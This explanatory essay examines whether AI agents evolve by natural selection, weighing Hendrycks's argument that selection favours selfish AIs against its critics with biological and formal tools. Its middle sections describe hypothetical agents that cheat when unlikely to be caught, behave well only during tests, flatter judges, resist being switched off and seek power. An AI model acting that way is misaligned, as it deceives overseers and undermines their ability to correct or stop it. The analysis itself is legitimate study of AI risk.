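# Natural selection among AI agents and what would count as fitness for them

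## What does it mean to say that AI agents evolve by natural selection?

In an 1863 letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, titled *Darwin Among the Machines*, Samuel Butler proposed that machines descend from earlier machines much as species do, with usefulness to people taking the place of natural selection. He expected machines to eventually rule the world, but thought they would need people to make new machines until they could reproduce by themselves.

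Some researchers expect competition among companies, armies and AI systems to act on AI as natural selection acts on living things, because it affects which systems people copy and which they abandon. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that this process will favour systems that spread to the detriment of humans. Two philosophers, Boudry and Friederich, answer in *The Selfish Machine* that people still choose which systems to keep, so AI development is more like dog breeding than evolution in the wild. Both sides start from the same textbook definition of natural selection but disagree about how much follows from it.

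An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal over many steps with little supervision. It takes in information, chooses an action, such as running code or sending an email, and uses the result to choose the next one. Most current agents are built around a model, which is a very large set of numbers called weights. Other software gives the model instructions, memory and access to tools. During training, an automatic procedure repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights so that the model's outputs score better, first at predicting text and then at tasks the developers care about. The finished weights are stored in a file that a company can copy exactly. The company can deploy thousands of copies at once for different customers, train one copy further to make a new version, and withdraw the old version when it is no longer profitable. A chain of systems, each derived from an earlier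 one, is called a lineage.

### Selection without genes

Natural selection is the change in a population's make-up that occurs when some variants leave more successors than others and successors resemble their sources. Charles Darwin could work out his theory decades before anyone knew what DNA does in inheritance because the argument requires only these two conditions.

The usual summary of natural selection comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, who set out three principles in *The Units of Selection* (1970). Individuals in a population differ in their bodies and behaviour. Those differences go with different rates of survival and reproduction. Fitness is also heritable, meaning that parents' contribution to later generations correlates with their offspring's. Fitness here means how much a variant tends to propagate in a given environment, so it can change when the environment does.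 Lewontin described test-tube experiments in which an enzyme copied strands of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, with occasional errors. In the plain mixture, the original strand and a certain mutant were equally fit, both doubling every minute. When the experimenters added a substance that interferes with the copying, the mutant became fitter, doubling in 2.0 minutes while the original took 4.1.

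Lewontin did not specify a mechanism of inheritance, and he remarked that cultural inheritance would work as well as genetic inheritance. He did not require scarcity either. If two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use, they are still under selection if one divides faster than the other.

In 1985 he restated the conditions more abstractly, as principles of variation, heredity and differential fitness: the members of a population vary, offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals, and different variants leave different numbers of offspring, either immediately or in remote generations. In this version parents pass on traits, whereas in the 1970 version they passed on fitness. Hendrycks's list matches the 1985 version but calls heredity "retention". In his textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith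 notes that the 1985 version does not require variation to be random. Selection can still operate when new variants tend in some direction, even a useful one. This makes the theory easier to apply to engineering, where designers produce most new variants on purpose.

Hendrycks uses web browsers to show how something lifeless can meet the three conditions. Browsers vary: early ones such as Mosaic displayed simple static pages, and later ones added video, tabs and pop-up blockers. They have heredity, since programmers usually write a new version by altering the code of the last one, and sometimes borrow from a rival (Microsoft's Edge uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome). They also differ in fitness. Chrome gained many users, while Internet Explorer, Microsoft's older browser, became known as slow and insecure and lost users until Microsoft issued the final version in 2022.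 The browsers met all three conditions even though they didn't copy themselves and people did all the writing, downloading and deleting.

### The Price equation

Godfrey-Smith points out that a population can meet Lewontin's conditions for evolution by natural selection, which Lewontin called sufficient, and still not change. In his example, there are four asexual creatures, two large and two small. The large pair leaves three offspring, two large and one small, and the small pair leaves one small offspring. The creatures vary in size, they inherit size imperfectly, and the large ones out-reproduce the small ones, yet the new generation again has two large members and two small. Imperfect inheritance lowered the average size by exactly as much as the difference in reproduction raised it.

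An equation that George Price published in the early 1970s keeps the two influences apart. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gives it in this common form:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

The letter z stands for any measurable trait, such as size, and w for fitness, which in the simplest case is the number of successors an individual leaves. A bar marks an average over the population, so w̄ is mean fitness and Δz̄ is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. Δz without the bar is the average trait value of one parent's offspring minus the parent's own value. Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, and E is the average over all parents.

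Cov(w, z) is the selection term. If larger creatures leave more offspring, it is positive and selection pushes average size up. It is zero if all the creatures are the same size or all leave the same number of offspring, so it can be nonzero only if two of Lewontin's conditions hold. The other term, E(w Δz), reflects heredity. It measures the average difference between parents and their offspring, giving more weight to parents who leave many. If heredity fails altogether, so that every parent's offspring average out at the old population mean, this term exactly cancels the first. In the example of the four creatures, with large as 2 and small as 1, the terms are +0.25 and −0.25.

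To derive the equation, let q be the share of the old population that belongs to a given type, and q′ the share of the new population that descends from that type. The new average is the sum of q′ times the descendants' trait values, and the old average is the sum of q times the ancestors' values. The difference between these averages is the sum of the changes in shares, weighted by the old trait values, plus the sum of the changes in trait values, weighted by the new shares. Since q′ equals q multiplied by w/w̄, the first part is the covariance divided by mean fitness, and the second is E(w Δz) divided by mean fitness. None of these steps depends on biology. Frank stresses that the second term includes all change other than selection, whatever the cause. If a company makes more copies of its best-selling models and retrains each copy before release, the effect of sales belongs to the first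 term and the effect of retraining to the second.

Some critics call Price's equation empty because it follows from definitions alone. They compare it to a footballer explaining that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, replies that a child learning the game needs exactly that information. On his view, the equation defines selection in any domain but does not predict what selection will do. This defence seems right. Hendrycks can fairly cite the equation to show that selection among programs is selection in the full sense of the word, but it does not show which traits of an AI agent will be associated with more copies. That depends on the environment, and above all on who or what does the selecting.

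### When people do the selecting

Darwin prepared his readers for natural selection by first describing how people breed animals. In what he called methodical selection, a breeder has a result in mind and mates only the animals that come nearest to it. Unconscious selection falls between this and natural selection. A man who keeps pointers wants good dogs and breeds from the best he has, without intending to change the breed, but over the generations he and others like him change it anyway. Darwin then turned to natural selection in the wild, where nobody chooses. Selection by people is now usually called artificial selection. Butler wrote that it acts more promptly than natural selection, but that natural selection is surer because people make mistakes.

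All three processes have counterparts in AI. A developer who tests ten candidate models for obedience and releases the most obedient one is selecting methodically. Customers who renew their subscription to whichever assistant they enjoy most are more like Darwin's man with the pointers, because they influence the next generation of assistants without meaning to. If a program spread from computer to computer without permission and its copies varied, something like natural selection would act on them.

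Lewontin's conditions do not distinguish selection by breeders from selection by the environment. The second condition requires only that variants reproduce at different rates, whether because of a drought or a breeder's preference. Dogs bred for meekness meet every condition, because they vary in temperament, they pass temperament on, and breeders prevent the aggressive ones from reproducing. Dog breeding can therefore be called "natural selection" in a broad sense, and Boudry and Friederich regard that as a matter of wording. They object to arguments that establish natural selection in the broad sense and then draw conclusions that hold only where nobody with foresight decides what survives. This report calls that narrower process blind selection. It uses "selector" for whoever or whatever decides which systems people keep and copy, such as a training process, a developer, a customer or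 a regulator. Hendrycks knows the distinction but deliberately sets it aside, arguing that competition leaves human selectors little freedom.

### Paradigm and marginal cases

A population can satisfy the three conditions and still evolve in a way that has little in common with how finches or bacteria evolve. This point is central to Godfrey-Smith's *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009). He defines a Darwinian population as a collection of things that can evolve by natural selection, and he places such populations on a spectrum from paradigm cases to marginal ones.

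Several features place a case closer to the paradigm end. Copying is accurate but still produces some new variants, and variation is plentiful. The fitness landscape is smooth, meaning that a small change in design usually makes a small change in fitness, so a population can improve gradually. Differences in reproduction depend on the individuals' own traits rather than on luck or location. An antelope that outruns lions because it has longer legs fits this last feature well. Internet Explorer in its best years fits it less well because, by Hendrycks's account, Microsoft sustained its use by preventing users from removing it. Many paradigm populations also have specialised parts for reproduction, such as eggs and sperm in animals.

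Competition also belongs on the list. Lewontin's bacteria evolve without competing, since they have more broth than they need, but Godfrey-Smith considers a population closer to a paradigm case when one individual's reproductive success reduces another's. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (Matthewson 2015) develops the claim that this kind of competition is a core attribute.

Boudry and Friederich's marginal cases include slime moulds, which have no clear divide between generations, and empires, which grow and shrink at different rates but do not have offspring in any definite sense. Most computer viruses are marginal for a different reason, which is that they copy themselves very well but hardly vary. Godfrey-Smith contrasts biological evolution, in which a successful variant spreads by reproducing, with trial-and-error learning, in which something in an animal's brain registers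 the good result of a behaviour and causes the animal to repeat it. Training a single model looks more like trial-and-error learning, because a central procedure keeps the adjustments that worked, but the market in finished models is harder to classify.

The grading matters because the familiar lessons of evolutionary biology, including that nature is full of ruthless creatures, come mostly from populations near the paradigm end. Boudry and Friederich think AI development lies some way from that end, chiefly because people direct both the variation and the selection with foresight.

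### Selfish behaviour and self-interest

The word "selfish" has caused much confusion in this debate. Hendrycks uses it only to describe behaviour that spreads an organism's or program's own information, often at the expense of others. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, drives an infected ant to the tip of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to swallow them both and become the fluke's next host. The fluke intends none of this. Hendrycks likewise counts it as selfish when an AI system takes over a task and leaves a worker without a job, even if the system has no concept of a human.

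This way of speaking owes much to the biologist Richard Dawkins, who described genes as selfish in 1976. Genes persist as copies for many generations after the organisms carrying them die, so a biologist can often explain an adaptation by asking which gene it helps to spread. The selfishness is a metaphor, since genes have no desires, and a gene may spread by making an animal generous. Hendrycks gives the example of a worker bee that stings an intruder and dies. The sting protects relatives that carry much of the same genetic information, so the act is selfish when judged by whether it helps that information spread. Boudry and Friederich discuss cocker spaniels, whose floppy ears and soft fur appeal to breeders. One could say that the spaniels' genes use these traits to manipulate breeders into copying them, but the breeders' preference explains the same facts, and it would be a mistake to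 conclude that the spaniels themselves are selfish.

Self-interest, by contrast, is the motive of an agent that values its own continuation or advantage for its own sake. Boudry and Friederich propose a similar test for AI: a system is selfish in the ordinary sense to the extent that its continued existence is among its unconditional goals, regardless of what its designers want. A chess program plays to win, but it fails this test because it has no conception of what it is or how it came about. Ambition is a different motive, the wish for influence or resources beyond what the assigned task requires. Butler expected machines to rule, but he wrote that "ambition will never torture them."

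An AI system can behave selfishly without having a selfish motive. Hendrycks observes that some people are more likely to preserve an AI system that pleads with them not to turn it off, whether or not it is sentient. The pleading then counts as selfish behaviour, but the system may only be reproducing lines that are common in the fiction it learned from. Conversely, an agent that cared only about its own survival and power might spread badly. As Hendrycks explains, an individual can sometimes propagate its information better by giving resources to its offspring or by dying for its relatives. Proving that selection favours selfish behaviour among AI agents would therefore not show that it favours self-interest or ambition. Anyone who wants to draw that second conclusion has to explain why the motive would help a system spread more than the behaviour alone does.

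## What is the argument that selection will favour selfish AI agents?

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be ones that spread in ways that harm humans. He thinks people can predict this before they know how engineers will build future systems, much as astronomers could predict eclipses before they fully understood gravity.

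Selection could favour selfish agents even if nobody intends it. Some developers may build agents that put people first, but Hendrycks expects others to build less considerate agents that outcompete them. He also expects the process to reinforce itself, because selfish agents would take over decisions from people, who would then have less power to select against selfishness.

### From writing emails to running the company

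Hendrycks illustrates the argument with a story that he calls speculative. Companies begin by using AI agents for small tasks such as writing emails. As the agents improve, each company gives them its own goals, such as planning a marketing campaign, and side-constraints, which are rules they must follow while pursuing those goals (such as "don't lie"). Employees check the agents' work carefully at first, but stop after months without a correction. The company also stops writing detailed instructions, since an agent that has produced good advertisements for a year can probably devise the next campaign alone. The agents need wider powers for such open-ended work, so the company gives them bank accounts, control over other agents and authority to hire and fire. Companies that are slower to hand over control lose business to their competitors. Eventually the agents design their own successors,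 and the original designers' intentions matter less with each generation.

The story is persuasive because each decision in it is sensible for the company that makes it, but it depends heavily on competition. Hendrycks contrasts it with a happier story in which a single trustworthy laboratory discovers how to build human-level AI and sells it to everyone at a reasonable price, so that nearly all agents reflect that laboratory's intentions. He thinks this very unlikely, but he accepts that unprecedented global coordination could end the competition and prevent natural selection. The premise that selection may dominate AI development is therefore an uncertain empirical claim about how companies and states will behave, and it does not follow from Lewontin's conditions.

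Hendrycks supports the bet with the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. The later program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. It soon became far stronger than Deep Blue, and the same method works for other games, but nobody can tell from the program why it makes a particular move. Language models have since acquired abilities that their developers did not plan and noticed only after release. Hendrycks blames this loss of control on the race to build impressive models, but researchers might have given up that control even without rivals, because the opaque methods worked so much better.

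### How AI agents meet Lewontin's conditions

Hendrycks expects variation because many agents are more useful than one. Armies, companies and private customers want different things, so they will adapt models to their own needs. A group of different models usually predicts more accurately than any one of them, since their errors partly cancel out. A mixed population is also less likely to share a fatal weakness. These are good reasons to expect more than one agent, but thousands of copies of the same company's model would add much less variation than thousands of different models.

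Hendrycks argues that agents can inherit traits without reproducing, for example when a developer trains a new agent to imitate an old one's behaviour. Even a model trained from scratch usually resembles earlier ones, because engineers reuse the designs, data and training environments that worked before. He is right that the Price equation requires only some similarity between one iteration and the next, but selection produces little evolution when that similarity is slight.

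Differences in fitness are the easiest condition to establish, because companies copy some systems more than others. They also imitate their rivals' successes, as other platforms did when they adopted TikTok's short-video format.

He adds that AI could evolve extremely fast. Evolution depends on the number of generations, and a human generation takes nine months of pregnancy and about twenty years of upbringing. An agent that can rewrite its own code might go through several generations in minutes, so millions or billions could pass within one human lifetime. The arithmetic is roughly right if an agent revises itself a thousand times an hour, which comes to about 700 million revisions in eighty years. In a TIME essay, *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (Hendrycks 2023), he notes that biologists have seen meaningful evolution in fruit flies in fewer than ten generations. Heredity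 would still hold at this speed, because each version resembles the one just before it.

The estimate applies only to agents that revise themselves without waiting for people. A company that releases two major models a year would produce 160 generations in those eighty years. Revisions also differ from generations of selection. If an agent rewrites itself a thousand times before anything compares it with a rival, it has produced new variants, but selection among agents has acted only once.

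Hendrycks concludes that some natural selection among AI agents is certain and that only its intensity is uncertain. He writes in an appendix that a sceptic must argue either that selection will not occur at all, or that adaptation will be slow, agents will be few and similar, and competition will be mild.

Selection could be intense and still favour traits people like. A population can meet Lewontin's three conditions for obedience as easily as for deceitfulness. If customers keep obedient agents and discard deceitful ones, fiercer competition will make agents obedient sooner. Lewontin's conditions therefore imply that selection will occur, but the claim that it will favour selfishness needs separate support.

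### Why the less scrupulous agent would spread

Some of that support comes from biology. Male lions often kill cubs that other males have fathered, because the mother is then ready to mate again sooner. A gene that made lions care for all cubs equally would soon become rare. Cuckoos lay eggs in other birds' nests and avoid the work of feeding their young. Hendrycks acknowledges that animals also help one another, especially relatives, but argues that the mechanisms behind this would not extend to AI agents' treatment of people. Examples from animals can show only that selection often rewards selfish behaviour, so he uses side-constraints to explain why it would do so among AI agents.

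Two companies might give equally capable agents the same goal but different constraints. One tells its agent "never break the law", and the other, which is less responsible, tells its agent "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent can do everything the first can, and it has some extra options. On most tasks these options don't help, and the two agents do equally well. Occasionally, though, an agent could make a large profit by stealing a trade secret or misleading a regulator, with little chance of discovery. The second agent does so and gets better results. Its owners see the results but not how it got them, so they expand its use, and competitors adopt similar agents.

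One step in the argument is close to a mathematical truth. An agent that picks the best option from a full list does at least as well as one that picks from only part of it, provided that both judge the options correctly and the length of the list changes nothing else. Even a small advantage adds up over many rounds of copying. If two agents start out equally common and the less scrupulous one leaves 1 per cent more copies in each round, its copies outnumber the other's by 2.7 to 1 after 100 rounds and by about 145 to 1 after 500.

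The assumption that nothing else changes is doubtful, because people treat an agent differently if they believe it would cheat. They may refuse to give it their accounts, or insist on expensive checks. Let p be the share of tasks on which secret lawbreaking would pay, g the average gain on such a task after allowing for the risk of discovery, and s the average loss per task because people distrust agents of this type. The less scrupulous agent spreads faster only if

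p × g > s

Hendrycks gives good reason to think that g is positive for an agent that judges its chances well, since such an agent would decline bad gambles. He does not estimate p, g or s, so the conclusion that the less scrupulous agent generally wins is an empirical guess.

Hendrycks's best reason for making the bet is that people must be able to recognise a selfish agent to distrust it. If nobody can tell the two agents apart, s is close to zero. Volkswagen installed software that made its cars run cleanly during American emissions tests and pollute more on the road, and buyers could not see the difference. Hendrycks expects capable agents to recognise tests in a similar way and behave well until the tests are over. He adds that human societies have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations without eliminating either, because many offenders restrain themselves when they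 are likely to be caught. However, investigators exposed Volkswagen's software in 2015 and the company paid heavily, which suggests that the result depends on how often and how soon people discover such tricks.

### Four traits that would help an agent spread

Unrelated animals have evolved eyes, teeth and camouflage independently because these are useful in many ways of life. Biologists call this convergent evolution. Hendrycks speculates that very differently designed AI agents might likewise converge on certain traits.

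The most obvious is being useful, since people adopt products that help them. Appearing useful can also work. Developers train models partly by rewarding answers that human judges consider true. When a model knows more than its judges, a false answer that agrees with their beliefs may score better than a true one that does not. A model may also do better by leaving out inconvenient information, or by telling users what they want to hear rather than what is good for them. This is the best supported of the harmful traits on his list, because it follows from how people reward models and does not require the model to have any plans of its own.

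Hendrycks argues that selection would also favour self-preservation. An organisation is more likely to remove an AI system that is easy to turn off than one so tightly integrated into its daily work that turning it off would be disruptive. An agent could improve its chances by persuading its operators that an off-switch makes it less reliable, or by making them depend on it for their basic needs. In his TIME essay, Hendrycks treats this selection as the deeper problem with the reply that people can always switch AI off, writing that "we will select against AIs that are easy to turn off".

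He regards it as true by definition that an AI that does not preserve itself is less likely to propagate, but this confuses lasting with spreading. A company may keep an old payroll program for decades because nobody dares to remove it, even though no other company copies it. Buyers may also prefer a system they can stop or replace, as they do with industrial machines. Being hard to remove would increase an AI's fitness only if it did not put off new users.

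The last trait is power-seeking. An agent with more money, information and influence can do more for its creator, who then has a reason to keep it and give it more work. It could also use its influence to pressure people into adopting it. Its usefulness to its creator explains why companies would give agents power, as they do in the story of the email assistant, but does not show that agents would seek more than the task requires.

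### Comparing human and AI fitness

Hendrycks claims in his paper's title that selection favours AIs over humans, so he has to compare their fitness. He treats automation as a sign of which is fitter, because when an employer replaces a worker with an AI system, the system has spread into a role a person used to fill.

He expects AI systems to eventually outperform people at almost everything. Microprocessors operate between a million and a billion times faster than neurons. Even at a million times faster, an AI would have about eleven days of thinking time for every second. It could read every book on a subject, and it might work with millions of others at once, while people can maintain only about 100 to 200 meaningful relationships. It could also copy itself perfectly, whereas a child shares only half of each parent's genome.

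The comparison of speeds is the weakest of these points, because a language model needs billions of processor steps to produce one word. Hendrycks adds the condition "all else being equal", but present systems are far from meeting it.

Outperforming people also differs from being fitter than they are. Hendrycks recalls John Henry, the railway worker of American legend who beat a steam drill and died from the effort. Steam drills did replace workers who drilled by hand, but they spread because people wanted tunnels, and they did not compete with people for food or land. To reduce human fitness, AI systems would have to compete with people for something people need and be able to manage without human help.

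Hendrycks acknowledges that many evolving things pose no such threat, because car designs are not agents and political parties cannot exist without people. He argues that AI agents could eventually have neither limitation, and that AI would resemble an invasive species if no task still depended on people. Whether the economy will ever reach that point is an empirical question that Lewontin's conditions cannot settle.

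In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside compare AI agents to an imaginary new species of human that never dies of old age, thinks and acts 30 per cent faster every year, and can produce adult offspring for a few thousand dollars. Such a species would surely gain more influence over the future than ordinary people. But these imaginary humans presumably have desires of their own from the start, and the argument has to prove, among other things, that AI agents would have such desires.

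### Fitness convergence

Many earlier writers on AI risk relied on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would all find survival and resources useful. In the standard example, a powerful AI whose only goal is to make paperclips tries to take over the world because that would let it make more paperclips. The argument is about what a single agent would do if it reasoned well about its goal.

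Instrumental convergence is the prediction that agents with different ends will use similar means. Hendrycks's appendix contrasts it with what he calls fitness convergence, the prediction that the ends themselves will become the same across a population. Suppose some agents can edit their own code, including their values, and some of them rewrite themselves to value fitness directly. An agent that also values beauty, or its users' happiness, will sometimes give up a chance to spread for the sake of these things, so over time it will lose ground to agents that never do.

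Hendrycks doubts that the paperclip maker would do well against rivals that lack its senseless obsession. He also thinks that an agent that hoards power can be less fit than one that shares power with others like it. He therefore expects limits on extreme behaviour that the older argument does not include, and he does not need a training accident to explain where dangerous goals come from. He still uses instrumental reasoning, however, and his lecture slides describe self-preservation, deception and power-seeking as instrumentally useful for propagating information.

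Fitness convergence goes further beyond the three conditions than any other step in the argument. Agents would have to be able to rewrite their values, and some would have to rewrite them to aim at fitness. Aiming at fitness would then have to work better than aiming at something that merely tends to increase it. Animals have spread over the whole planet by wanting food and mates, with no idea of fitness. As long as customers choose which agents to keep, an agent that cares only about pleasing them could spread faster than one that calculates how to multiply.

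### Cowen's request for a model

In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, an April 2023 post on Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen objected that Hendrycks had reached an extreme conclusion without a formal model. Cowen wrote that biologists and economists have plenty of models of competition, and asked why Hendrycks had not applied them. He reported that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80 per cent, and asked what analysis justified announcing that figure.

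Cowen named two factors that any model should include. One is that people, at least in the early days, will reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. It is not obvious that they would choose ruthless ones. Cowen said he does not look for ruthlessness when he hires a research assistant, but added that this might depend on the context and wondered whether finance bots would be the dangerous ones.

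The contract also matters. Economists use principal-agent models to study how one party (the principal) can get another (the agent) to act on its behalf, usually by tying pay to results. A risk-neutral agent, one that does not mind risk, can take on all the gains and losses from its work, which gives it full incentive to do what the principal would want. Cowen suggested that people might get this ideal result from risk-neutral AIs. Risk-averse AIs would do less work than is ideal, though often still a fair amount. If they did no work, people might stop investing in them, which is a form of selection.

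Cowen did not build the model either, but his first factor bears directly on the weakness in the argument about side-constraints. In the inequality above, s stands for people's preference for trustworthy assistants, and a model would show how large s must be to outweigh the gains from cheating. His second factor is less convincing. A contract works only if the AI wants something that people can give or withhold, and only if people can measure the results they contracted for, which they cannot do in Hendrycks's examples of concealed cheating.

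### Later versions of the argument

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* repeats both premises and the example of the two side-constraints. It contains no formal model of the selection process, but Hendrycks and colleagues do argue that people have only nominal influence over which AIs succeed. Their example is OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a nonprofit and adopted a "capped-profit" structure in 2019 to raise money. Some of its safety-minded employees left to found Anthropic, which later also decided it had to sell products. These events show that competition changes companies, but they are weaker evidence of how it changes agents, since a company under commercial pressure may still prefer obedient models if obedient models sell.

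Their other example is the software that chooses what people see on social media. They describe its development as "survival of the most addictive", because platforms keep and improve the versions that hold users' attention and drop the rest. The example supports Hendrycks's important point that people can remain in charge of selection and still select something harmful, but it doesn't support the idea that the software acquires aims of its own.

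The paper also concedes that people would at first select cooperative AIs, but predicts that this will end once AIs run most processes and deal mainly with one another. Cowen limited his claim to the early days, so the two sides agree about that period. They disagree about whether people will ever stop selecting AIs, and whether agents would keep the habits that people had selected in them.

Hendrycks has stated the conclusion with varying confidence. The 2023 paper says that AI agents will likely be selfish, while the headline claim of his lecture slides is that advanced AIs will be selfish because natural selection "will dominate" the choice of the most influential ones. His textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (Hendrycks 2025), places evolutionary pressures in a chapter on collective action problems, in which individuals who each act sensibly produce a result that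 none of them wants. A summary on the book's website, AI Safety Book's *Evolutionary Pressures*, is more cautious than the slides. It says that such pressures will likely apply and treats selfish systems as the default outcome.

The summary also gives a new reason for expecting selfishness. Individual organisms can evolve to help their relatives, as worker bees do. For AI, however, the summary treats information as the relevant level of selection and claims that no similar mechanism produces altruism there. This makes the conclusion easier to defend but less alarming. If "selfish" means only that something promotes its own spread, any information that spreads will look selfish, and so would an assistant that gained users by treating them well. Choosing information as the level of selection does not show that its spread would harm people.

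## What exactly would be copied and inherited?

Natural selection changes populations, so anyone who applies it to AI has to decide what the members are. That choice affects what counts as a birth or a death. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes how OpenAI withdrew its chatbot model GPT-4o in August 2025 and restored it within days because users campaigned for its return. If the members are files of weights, nothing died, since OpenAI must have kept the file. If they are separate chats, each with its own running copy of the model, deaths were routine long before the withdrawal. By Lopez's rough estimate, people had started 15.8 billion such chats since April.

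### From a weights file to a company

A weights file is the easiest candidate to define. Its copies are normally exact, so new variants arise only when people change one, for example by training it further or by rounding its numbers to save memory (quantisation). A variant is lost when someone deletes its last copy. Until then, people can bring it back into use after any length of time, unlike an extinct animal.

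Each session of a model running on a server is a separate instance. Instances of the same model differ in what their users have typed and in the random choices the software makes while generating text. An instance ends with its session and usually passes nothing on. In this respect, instances are more like skin cells than animals, because they multiply and die in huge numbers while the lineage continues elsewhere. The main exception is when a developer trains the next model on records of old sessions.

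A company copies an agent by duplicating its model, instructions, tools and memory, creates a variant by changing any of these, and ends the agent by deleting them all. It can also replace the model with a newer one and keep the instructions and memory. The result could count as the same agent with a new part, or as the offspring of two parents. If customers like an agent because of its instructions, selection spreads the instructions, and the model spreads with them only as long as people keep the two together.

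A persona is a character that a model plays, with a name, a manner and professed beliefs. One model can play thousands of personas, and several models can play nearly the same one. Users copy a persona by pasting a description of it into a new chat. The persona changes when they edit the description or try it on a different model, and it dies out when people stop asking for it.

Developers produce weights from a training recipe, a combination of data, code and design choices. Engineers copy a recipe by reusing it, vary it by changing the data, code or design, and abandon it when they find a better one. A recipe can outlast all the models it produced. Hendrycks observes that even models trained from scratch resemble earlier ones. This is heredity among recipes, because the new models take no weights from the old ones.

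Companies vary and compete, and some go bankrupt, but most grow without having offspring. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, is about the closest example of offspring in the industry. Habits spread between companies mainly by imitation. A company can also flourish while replacing every model it sells, so its survival is weak evidence that its models will survive.

Selection can act on several of these units at once, sometimes in opposite directions. A cancer cell outgrows its neighbours and kills the body they all depend on. Similarly, a persona that fascinates users might spread while ruining the reputation of the company whose model plays it. Anyone who claims that selection favours selfish AI therefore has to say which unit they mean, because a trait that helps a persona spread may be useless or harmful to the weights file, the agent or the company.

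### Copying by outside machinery

In ordinary use, people and servers do the copying for all these candidates. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith calls things that reproduce this way scaffolded reproducers, because they depend on machinery outside themselves. He distinguishes them from simple reproducers such as bacteria, which contain the machinery for making more of themselves, and from collective reproducers such as animals, whose cells can also reproduce. A virus is a scaffolded reproducer because it carries the instructions for making new viruses, but an infected cell makes them. A weights file likewise contains the information a copy needs, but cannot do anything until a computer reads it.

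Some philosophers would hesitate to call copying an AI model reproduction. In *Scaffolded Development*, Griesemer defends an account of reproduction based on material overlap, in which offspring form from parts of their parents, as a new bacterium forms from half of the old one. Copying a file to another server transfers a pattern but no material. Godfrey-Smith challenged the overlap criterion with examples from biology, including retroviruses and prions (misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold). His examples make it hard to exclude AI models on this ground alone. Lewontin's conditions for natural selection require resemblance between generations, and a copied file resembles its source more closely than any organism resembles its parent.

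Whoever controls the scaffold can stop the copying, which gives people a kind of power over AI models that they don't have over bacteria. But a lineage that depends on outside machinery can still be harmful, as viruses are. An infected cell copies viral genes even when this harms the cell. A server would likewise carry out copying commands from a program that had no permission to issue them. Protection therefore depends on people's judgement about what the server should copy and on their control of the machine.

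### How AI inheritance differs from genetics

A human child receives its genes from two parents at conception, but an AI system can inherit from any number of other systems, and at any time. It can also inherit what those systems learned, whereas nothing human parents learn changes the genes they pass on.

Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, comes closest to ordinary descent. The new model starts with all of its parent's weights, and so with whatever the parent learned in training. A blacksmith's children, by contrast, don't inherit the muscles he builds at work. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired improvements Lamarckian, after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed before Darwin that animals pass on what they gain by effort.

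Distillation passes on a model's behaviour without passing on its weights. Developers train one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can pick up the teacher's abilities and mannerisms even if it is much smaller and has a different design. Because distillation needs only the teacher's outputs, one company can distil a rival's model without obtaining its weights.

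Model merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging them. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) compares merging to sexual reproduction, except that a merged model can have more than two parents. Ideas also spread when engineers read competitors' papers or change employers, so an idea can reach the whole industry even if the model that first used it leaves no descendants.

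Biologists call the transfer of traits between contemporaries horizontal inheritance. Bacteria do this when they pass genes for antibiotic resistance to their neighbours. In AI, it means a trait can outlast the system that first had it. A company could withdraw a manipulative model while competitors kept the training method that made it manipulative. A good safety technique would spread just as readily.

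It is also unclear when retraining a model produces a new individual. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey describes centralised AI systems that accumulate improvements through repeated retraining as having "persistence without descent". He regards this as a Lamarckian process without Darwinian reproduction. The description fits a service whose owner updates it in place and deletes the old version. It fits less well when the owner keeps several versions on sale, because the versions can then compete and the owner can choose which to develop further.

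### Model families on Hugging Face

Laufer and colleagues have collected the best data on heredity among AI models. They studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to download and modify. For each model, they recorded the licence, task, languages and, if the developer had declared one, the parent model. They also collected documentation pages, called model cards, for about two thirds of the models.

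The declared links form family trees. One tree begins with an IBM language model and contains 147 models across five generations. The IBM model has 18 children, only two of which have children of their own. Some other trees span nearly 40 generations.

To measure resemblance, the researchers treated each model's metadata like DNA. They counted its terms, gave rare terms more weight, and calculated how much two models' profiles overlapped. For this analysis they used only links between a fine-tuned model and its parent, so that every model had a single parent. Members of the same family were much more alike than models chosen at random, but siblings were more alike than parent and child, which is the opposite of what random mutation would produce.

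Suppose that fine-tuning moves every child of a model by the same amount d along some scale and adds independent random scatter with variance σ². The average squared difference is then d² + σ² between parent and child, and 2σ² between two siblings. With random scatter alone, siblings would differ more from each other than from their parent. Siblings are closer to each other than to their parent only if d² is larger than σ², so this pattern implies that developers are changing their models in similar directions.

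Some of that shared change may reflect only how models are documented. Hugging Face's metadata include a tag naming a model's parent. Siblings share this tag, which would make them look more similar if the comparison counted it. Many developers also use the same software to fill in the documentation. About 30 per cent of derived models have cards that contain the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically".

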